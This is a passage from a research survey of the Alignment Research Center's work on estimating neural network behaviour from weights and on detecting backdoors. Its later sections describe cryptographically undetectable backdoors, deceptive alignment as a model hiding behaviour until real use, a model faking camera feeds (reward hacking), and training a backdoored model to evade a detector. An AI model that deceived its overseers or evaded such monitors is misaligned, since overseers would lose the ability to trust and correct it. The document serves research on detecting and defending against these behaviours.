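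If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim. In the satisfiability problem, that would mean that every list of conditions with no valid setting has a short proof that none exists. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

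To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast verifier fails, either because some circuits have property P without any usable explanation or because the verifier also accepts advice for too many random circuits. This would prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out the extremely unlikely case of a circuit that has the property by luck. Evidence for the conjecture is more likely to come from a particular verifier that keeps working, and evidence against it from a family of circuits that researchers keep failing to explain.

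The conjecture supports ARC's programme because a trained network is an outrageous coincidence by the standards of random weights, making far fewer errors on its training data than a random network would. If every coincidence this large has a compact explanation, then so does the trained network's performance, and the advice could contain that explanation. Neyman writes that if the conjecture proved false, ARC might stop believing that networks can be explained in this sense and change direction, unless the only fault was in how he had stated it. The support is indirect, however, because the conjecture concerns one property of one kind of circuit, and the verifier's advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

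Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, adapt the conjecture from reversible circuits to neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, as they are for random reversible circuits. They found that very wide networks with suitable settings meet this condition only if the activation function, the fixed rule that each neuron applies to the sum it receives, is non-linear and averages zero over inputs that follow a bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average above zero, and outputs for different inputs become more alike with every layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's result fixes this. The rare property in the conjecture could then be that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. Dunbar and Aaronson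 write that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

Most interpretability research aims to help people understand parts of a network, for instance by finding a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also studies the internals closely, with some similar tools, but it wants a complete explanation that an algorithm can use. This explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC's safety reason for this choice is that people may be unable to understand the structures that make a model dangerous.

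This lets researchers judge an explanation by how accurate its estimates are instead of how convincing it sounds. It also sets a higher standard, since a description of a few important mechanisms may satisfy a reader but leave out the one that causes a rare catastrophe. The disadvantage is that people can't check the advice for mistakes, so they have to rely on the theory behind the estimator and on tests in cases where they already know the answer.

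### How plausible is the principle?

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the claim from random sampling to every estimation method. They conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any of them if it is also given the history of how the parameters were trained or selected. They reason that checking blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check.

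They call this conjecture bold and give an example. Suppose two neural networks play chess and someone wants to know how often the first will beat the second. The usual method is to let them play. If the conjecture is true, an algorithm could estimate this just as accurately without any games, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies. A hundred games with no draws give the win rate to within about five percentage points, so the algorithm would have to match that accuracy using about as much computation as those games take.

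The argument about blind checking is persuasive when someone already knows the structure, as with the ten bits that decide the circuit's output. The chess networks are harder because their strategies are spread over millions of weights. The estimator has to use knowledge of those strategies within the time limit, while sampling doesn't require it. Heuristic arguments have an encouraging record in number theory, but people found the decisive connections by hand, sometimes only after centuries of work.

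The post *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* rejects the foundation of ARC's approach. It argues that statistical reasoning, such as the presumption of independence, is entirely separate from chains of logical deduction, and that ARC is wrong to expect a single formalism to combine them. No estimator meets the 2022 requirements, which fits this criticism but could also mean that the problem is hard and few people have worked on it.

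The weakest part of the Alignment Research Center's approach is finding structure and turning it into advice. In its 2026 account, ARC says it has no catalogue of the kinds of structure that can occur and no settled way to write them down. Its best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero has a huge number of weights, but the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to recreate it. Recreating it from that short description would be very slow, so the advice might also need longer descriptions that run faster. ARC calls many of these ideas half-baked because it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It says that finding good toy examples would be major progress, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

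## Has estimation from weights beaten sampling?

ARC has a proof and test results showing that estimation from weights can predict the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of arithmetic. There is much less evidence for trained networks, which are the kind people use.

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's early tests used trained networks. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular word on random inputs, when the word was too rare for sampling to measure.

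Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare word more likely, then corrects for drawing them too often. If the search draws some kind of input 1,000 times as often as normal, each hit on that kind counts as a thousandth of a hit.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the score each word receives before the model picks the highest. The rare word may never score highest, but the method can still measure how far it is from the top score. If that gap averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of 4, it must shrink by five standard deviations before the model would pick the word. If the gap follows a bell curve, the chance of that is about 3 in 10 million.

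Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat naive sampling. The result was mixed for ARC because neither approach does what ARC wants. Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, and no search could find one for a model that is triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048. Activation extrapolation doesn't need one, but it assumes that scores on unseen inputs follow the same curve as scores on sampled ones. According to *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models, including networks with random weights.

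### Describing a layer without running it

ARC uses cumulant propagation for these networks, a method Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. It follows a statistical description of all the inputs through the network at once, whereas an ordinary run follows a single input.

A small example shows what the description has to contain. A ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so if its input is standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If a third ReLU unit takes as its input the output of one such unit minus the output of another, this difference always has mean 0, but its variance depends on how the two original inputs are related. A simple estimate treats the difference as a bell curve, which makes the third unit's average output 0.399 times the standard deviation of the difference.

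| Inputs to the first two units | Average product of their outputs | Variance of the difference | Estimate for the third unit | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.159 | 0.682 | 0.329 | 0.282 |
| Identical | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite | 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

An estimator that ignored correlations would give 0.329 in all three rows. That estimate would be badly wrong for identical inputs, where the third unit always outputs zero.

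The estimate in the first row is also off, although it uses the right variance. Both units output zero a quarter of the time, so their difference is exactly zero far more often than it would be under a bell curve. Cumulants can measure this departure. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so nonzero ones show how a distribution differs from it. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant of the difference moves the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, closer to the true 0.282.

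Higher cumulants also detect relationships that don't show up in any pair of quantities. Let A and B be random signs, each +1 or −1, and let C be A × B. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But the product of all three is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is also 1.

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and works through the network as follows.

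1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. For covariances, this means multiplying the covariance matrix by the weight matrix on both sides.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the function by a sum of polynomials suited to bell curves (a Hermite expansion) and uses these to estimate the new cumulants.
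4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

Width helps because each neuron sums the outputs of the whole previous layer. The sum of many loosely related quantities roughly follows a bell curve, so the higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider, and the algorithm loses less accuracy by dropping them.

In the third step, a shortcut that works for the covariance between two neurons fails for a single neuron's variance. If two neurons have standard normal inputs and a small covariance, multiplying that covariance by 1/4 gives a good estimate of their covariance after ReLU, because ReLU has an average slope of 1/2 for each neuron. For a covariance of 0.1, the estimate is 0.025 and the exact answer is 0.0258. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which starts at 1. The shortcut then gives 0.25, while the true variance after ReLU is 0.341, and this error doesn't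 shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately, and when K is odd they also track one number that summarises the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. All layers have the same width n, and each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over inputs. Much of the earlier theory instead describes how random networks behave on average for a fixed input, which doesn't require looking at a particular network's weights.

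One run of a network takes on the order of n² steps. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs, and so a time of order

n²/ε².

The best version of cumulant propagation needs a time of order

n/ε².

For a width of 256 and a squared error of 1/65,536, these expressions give about 4.3 billion and 17 million steps, ignoring constants. Much of the reduction comes from how the algorithm stores the cumulants. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has 256³ entries, or about 17 million. Wu and colleagues found that they could represent it with much smaller tables and use these at every step without changing the answer.

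The guarantee has several conditions. The number of layers must stay fixed as the width n grows. The target squared error must be at most on the order of 1/n², since for looser tolerances the proof only shows that the method matches sampling. The target also can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, because the algorithm would then have to track ever higher orders. The guarantee is for the average error over random weights, so the error on a particular network could be larger. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it with more work, and they used ReLU in most of their tests.

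### Tests on networks of realistic width

The main tests used networks of width 256 with different numbers of layers. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion (2³⁴) random inputs. With four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling over amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases cumulant propagation matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling only by a factor of 1 to 10. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

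The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling. Wu and colleagues found that it still beat sampling on running time for networks with two hidden layers, but generally did less well than it had on operation counts. Their programs spend most of their time on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had not coded efficiently.

The counts also leave out work that the programs do. A table of covariances lists each pair of variables twice, once as A with B and once as B with A, and higher-order tables repeat entries more often. The programs process these repeats, but the researchers counted operations as if the programs skipped them. For the multiplication of a large fourth-order table by the weights, the adjusted count is only 5/32 of the full one. Better software could probably close much of the gap, as the researchers expect,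 but they haven't yet shown the speed-up in measured running times.

A more basic weakness is that the advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. At two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling did with the same number of operations. At four layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower, and at eight layers the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could increase the error.

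Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers, the squared error is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K.

Going from four layers to 32 at the same width would then multiply this limit by 8^K, which is 512 for K = 3. With sampling, each run takes longer in a deeper network, but the error from a given number of runs stays the same. The researchers believe a mechanistic method could also avoid the growing error, but they don't have one that does.

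The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened this problem to outsiders through a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random MLPs. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the existing methods break down as networks get deeper. In the first prize round, the networks had 32 layers and a width of 256, and contestants could use up to 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly enough to run a network 65,000 times.

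One August entry, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, came from a contestant using the name skibidi toilet (2026). Doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles the output, so the estimator handles the input's length exactly and only has to estimate the average over directions. It does this with cubature, which averages a function over carefully placed points. If good entries mostly choose better inputs to run the network on, they may win prizes without bringing ARC closer to predicting behaviour from weights.

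### Probabilities too small to sample

The results on rare events matter more for safety than the results on average output. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability that the input is above 3. They compared cumulant propagation up to third order with 5,695 sampling runs, which used a similar number of operations.

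For an event 100 times rarer than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, and otherwise gives one at least 100 times too high. At this level, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or roughly 1 in 57 million. For much rarer events, no method did significantly better than always estimating zero.

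One of the alternatives, close to the activation extrapolation of 2024, sampled the input to the threshold, fitted a bell curve and estimated the tail probability from it. It did worse, mainly because it left out the third-order and higher cumulants. A lopsided distribution can have the same mean and variance as a bell curve but have far more values beyond a distant threshold. Sampling the third-order cumulants helped, but calculating them from the weights helped more.

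ARC wants estimates like these for catastrophes, but the problem here is much easier. The rare event is one number exceeding 3 in an untrained network. A catastrophic action by a trained model would probably require many parts of the network to work together, and a description based on a few low-order statistics could miss that completely.

### Training on the estimates

If an algorithm can estimate a network's average loss (the score that training tries to lower), developers could train the network by adjusting its weights to reduce that estimate. This method, called mechanistic training, would not require running the network on any examples. In ordinary training, developers run the network on a batch of examples and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that batch.

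Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random network with layers 16 neurons wide, and the student's layers had 8. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. If A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student, that is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

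The right-hand side contains only means, variances and a covariance. The researchers therefore treated the two networks as one larger network receiving the same input twice, and estimated each term by cumulant propagation up to second order. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used about the same number of operations.

The researchers suggest two reasons. First, their method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights become less random as it learns. Second, a batch of examples gives a noisy estimate of the loss, but the noise changes from step to step and partly averages out. A mechanistic estimate has no noise, so if it is wrong in one direction, it may keep pushing the weights the wrong way.

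The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in mechanistic training less for its speed than for how the finished model would behave on new inputs. An action that occurs on one input in a billion and carries a loss of a billion adds 1 to the average loss. That might be more than everything else combined, but ordinary training would almost never sample the action. An accurate estimate from the weights would include this loss from the start, and training would reduce it even if the action had never occurred. ARC expects models trained this way to give up some ordinary performance to avoid rare disasters, and so to generalise very differently. This would help most if a distribution shift made the dangerous inputs common.

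The argument is sound if the estimates are accurate, but the distillation experiment didn't test it. The loss included no rare event with a large penalty, and the researchers compared how fast the student models learned, not how they behaved on unfamiliar inputs. Training against an estimate could also lead to weights for which the estimate is wrong, since those weights would score well too.

### From random to trained weights

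ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which one proves a statement for a first case and then shows that it carries over from each case to the next. Random networks are the first case, because every network starts training with random weights. The next step would be an algorithm that updates the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights.

Training makes estimation from weights harder because it can make high-order cumulants important. In a random network, many small effects largely cancel. If 10,000 effects each have a size of 0.01 and a random sign, their total is typically about 1. Training may give them all the same sign if that lowers the loss, and the total is then 100. An algorithm that drops each effect because it is small would miss this total.

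The Alignment Research Center began with problems that need no advice. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions, which is the size of the intersection of k half-spaces. For k = 2, if the two given directions are 60 degrees apart, the probability is 1/3. A first guess that multiplies the 1/2 probability of each condition gives 1/4.

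ARC's algorithm takes in the conditions one at a time. After each, it replaces the function built so far with the closest low-degree polynomial, which keeps the calculation from growing too large. Gabriel Wu (2025) named this general approach "deduction–projection" in his Harvard undergraduate thesis. The method deduces the effect of the next step exactly, then projects the result onto a simpler form. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the half-space problem is equivalent to finding how often all the neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active at once. The same approach also estimates how many settings satisfy a random list of conditions in the satisfiability problem.

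The first trained case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation may fail here, because training can choose second-layer weights that make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the whole network, up to its final activation function, with a polynomial. The advice consists of the polynomial's coefficients, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside training.

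The estimator must then compute an infinite sum to turn the coefficients into an average output. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force. When ARC described this work in 2025, it was still looking for a faster method for layers that are large but not enormous. It expected the finished algorithm to be complicated and possibly slower than sampling in practice. Even a full solution would not cover networks in which training changes every layer.

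Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights over and over, are a difficult case for estimation from weights even when the weights are random. In an MLP each layer has fresh random weights, so the next layer tends to scramble any accidental pattern. In a recurrent network the same weights act on the pattern at every step, and if they happen to strengthen it by 10% each time, it is 117 times as strong after 50 steps. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation a computer can, so a random one may contain a working mechanism by chance. ARC thinks solving this case might be major progress towards the matching sampling principle in general.

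For deep trained networks, there is only a rough idea of what the advice might be. It could describe a more structured random distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The estimator would then treat the weights as random again, but drawn from that distribution. ARC doubts that this works as stated. If a network begins by scrambling its own weights irreversibly, the structure that matters may be in the scrambled result, and a compact description of the original weights would help little.

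It is also unclear how an algorithm would find the advice. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues that an algorithm building an explanation piece by piece must decide which pieces to put its limited effort into, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply says that the plan has become more concrete and probably no longer requires solving that problem, because ARC now imagines a separate estimator for each computing budget.

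Real inputs don't follow a bell curve, so the Alignment Research Center would learn their distribution from data. In the simplest case, the inputs do follow a bell curve, with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and T examples are available. Running the examples through a ReLU unit and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of 0.341/T if the true mean is 0. Using the same examples to estimate the input mean, and then calculating the unit's average output, gives about 0.25/T, which is 27% lower. This improvement depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable formula for the text that people send to a chatbot.

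In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation in principle, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, so a similar automatic search could do both. He puts the chance of the second below 50%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

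## Can behaviour hidden in the weights be found?

Estimation from weights can work only if an algorithm can find the structure behind a model's behaviour. Cryptographers have proved that weights can contain structure that no efficient algorithm can find. Their proofs concern backdoors, which are changes a saboteur makes so that a model behaves differently when its input contains a rare trigger. A deceptively aligned model would resemble a backdoored one, with signs of real use as its trigger.

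### Backdoors that no efficient test reveals

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications. But a dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

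"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model such that nobody without the key can feasibly find, by black-box testing, even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Second, for certain simple networks, including one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data.

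Other researchers have extended the second result to some language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), these extensions are far from practical and require even the models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits.

In the strong form of obfuscation that cryptographers study, two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs become indistinguishable once scrambled. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. The Alignment Research Center accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case. Obfuscation doesn't contradict the basic form of the matching sampling principle, which requires only that good advice exists, since the advice could contain the unscrambled program. But recovering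 that advice from the finished weights may be infeasible.

### A game between attacker and defender

It may be easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to determine in advance whether a model has a backdoor. Recognising triggers would be enough for developers who can monitor a model's inputs during use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task, which it defines as a game.

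1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers yes or no to each input. The function must belong to an agreed class, such as all networks of a certain design.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger but differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
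4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which case it is.

Without the random draw in step 2, the attacker could make the two functions interchangeable, and no defender could do better than guessing, which wins half the time.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of all tables of yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions has a VC dimension of 1,000. If the attacker flips one entry in such a table, the new table looks just as normal as the old one. In a more restricted class, a function that departs from a normal one in only a few places has to be strange, and a defender can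 notice that. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is, up to the constant c, the larger of 1/2 and

1 − c × (VC dimension) × ε.

The defender takes a batch of random inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The batch is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with many batches and raises an alarm if most predictions contradict the suspect function's answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof requires batches of about 200,000 examples and gives the defender a 98.5% chance of winning.

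A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way, though harder to find by ordinary testing. But a network with a billion weights may have a VC dimension of a billion or more, and the same 98.5% would then apply only to backdoors that affect at most one input in a trillion. The learning step also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large network.

For defenders with limited computing power, the answer depends on how easily an algorithm can learn the functions in the class. If an efficient algorithm can learn any of them from random examples, then an efficient defence exists too. But Christiano and colleagues prove that some classes are easy to defend and hard to learn, at least when programs may consult a shared source of random answers. For the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if strong obfuscation is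 possible and one-way functions exist (a standard assumption in cryptography).

### Checking how the answer came about

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If the input bits are random, a leaf reached after k bits receives 1/2^k of the inputs. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and flags the input if its leaf is unusually deep.

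Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every question along both paths also gets different answers from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs, and this share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40. A random input has at most a 0.1% chance (1,000/2²⁰) of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more. Since the trigger was random, a is almost certainly below 20, so b is above 20. A defender who raises the alarm when an input reaches depth 20 will catch nearly every trigger and stop at most one ordinary input in a thousand.

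Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it analyses how the function reached its answer, without running the function on any other input. They consider mechanistic defences more promising against deceptive alignment than defences that relearn the function, because relearning relies on the same kind of process that would have produced the deceptive model.

They know of few mechanistic defences, however, and simple ones can fail. One idea for logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though each of its gates receives every combination at least one eighth of the time. The unusual combination appears only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

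The game also differs from deceptive alignment because its trigger is drawn at random. A deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data, so the theorems don't directly apply.

### Watching the model form

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to handle obfuscation with the explaining algorithm described earlier, which builds up the advice during training. Suppose a model discovers that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. People reviewing its plan to manufacture the chemical would see nothing wrong. If the advice contains the same discovery, an estimate of the chance of catastrophe can take the damage into account. ARC thinks it would be infeasible to extract all such facts from the finished weights but probably possible to record them during training.

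Whether hidden behaviour can be found depends on when it is concealed. Finding it is easiest when a developer trains a readable model and then scrambles it, because an observer can keep the earlier version. Christiano and colleagues note that in their impossibility proof, a defender who had seen the secret used to build the altered function could easily find the trigger.

Tampering that happens before training begins is harder to catch. In the second result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest company runs the standard training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the company later reveals those numbers. An observer who starts watching after the company has chosen the numbers would see an ordinary training run. ARC's proposed guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it limits the average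 error over random seeds and the company's seed isn't random.

Developers could address this by controlling the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The company would also have to prove that it followed the training algorithm, much as in the interactive proofs described earlier. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself and requires a standard training procedure, which rules out clients who are paying for the company's expertise.

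Ordinary training might also build a mechanism that is tangled from the start, so no readable version ever exists. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense. In that case, an algorithm with a record of every small change to the weights would still have to work out their combined effect. According to the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle, an algorithm can always do this with about as much computation as training. No one has proved or tested that claim for deep networks.

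### What training data can hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for the case where an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. These labels mark some inputs as triggers, and the training procedure has to learn the attacker's rule from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn is also too hard to install this way.

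Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a learnable rule and a hard rule that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the learnable rule, but both stayed at chance for the hard one.

The theorem does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness, as those in the earlier cryptographic results do. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. A company might collect some from its logs after an attack, but developers would want to act on a deceptively aligned model before its first failure, when nobody has any examples. Kaneko's result concerns how hard it is to reconstruct the rule of a known backdoor, which is a separate problem from discovering that a model has one.

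### Good results for the wrong reason

Developers face a related difficulty when they can't tell whether a good-looking output is really good, as with the robot arm that hid the ball from the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that its supervisors can't observe.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way around this problem that doesn't depend on the model's own report. It would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) cites Christiano's November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* for the idea.

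Suppose an AI system plans the security of a vault that holds a diamond, and predicts what three cameras will show after each plan. On trusted plans, all three cameras show the diamond because it is there. If it were gone, each camera would still show it 1% of the time, perhaps because the picture had frozen. If these faults are unrelated, all three would occur together once in a million cases. Now the system proposes a new plan. In its internal calculations the diamond leaves the vault, yet it predicts that all three cameras will show it. Unrelated faults would so rarely produce this result that something else is probably responsible, such as a step in the plan that feeds the cameras false pictures. The developers can reject the plan without identifying the cause.

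A plan carried out at night would also produce unusual pictures, but the method should accept it if the cameras show the diamond because the diamond is there. This is how the method is meant to differ from one that flags everything unfamiliar.

The example assumes an explanation of the model's usual behaviour that identifies which part of the network tracks the diamond, although nobody has labelled it. It also assumes a clear test for when two reasons are different. A network processes every input slightly differently, so a strict test would flag every input, while a loose test might accept false pictures as one more way for the cameras to agree.

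In his 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work, Mike Winer says that a working version of the idea would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it. But he also says that nobody has produced serious evidence for the idea and that it still isn't a well-defined conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well at all.

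### Tests of anomaly detectors

Researchers have also tested simpler detectors that look for statistically unusual activations. Johnston and colleagues trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". (These names are unrelated to the debaters in earlier sections.) The researchers used easy questions with four of the Alice-like names to teach the detectors what normal activations look like, then tested the detectors on harder questions with other names of both kinds.

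They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detectors that learned only from trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Llama, average of detectors |
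|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the best single detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. On some other tasks, Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do this for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still performed at about chance.

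If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with the average of 0.85 would catch only about a fifth of anomalous inputs when set to stop 1% of normal ones.

The closest match to ARC's idea is the set of questions on which the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so the output looks good for the wrong reason. One of the best detectors on Mistral scored 0.86 on these questions and 0.84 on those where the rule gives a wrong answer, so it didn't depend on visible mistakes. It may still have reacted to the name in the prompt rather than the faulty reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with a larger set, detection usually became harder, which supports their suspicion that earlier detectors had relied on the names.

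Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a second model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for the ones where their activations differ most. The method resembles the relearning defence of Christiano and colleagues, except that it compares activations instead of answers.

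The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. Prompts related to the trigger often stood out too, which could help an investigator who has never seen the trigger itself. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of these related prompts because they expected any large collection to contain some.

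Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their detector by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that this training couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the method depends on the comparison model being clean. If both models had acquired the same hidden behaviour, for instance because their developers trained them in similar ways, the method might find little difference between them.

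Some methods recover the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be around a fifth. The scanner looks for training examples that the model has memorised, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a method given no information about the trigger ranked one of the trigger's four pieces first among 49,152 candidates, and an investigator could then guess the rest.

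### Searching for planted objectives

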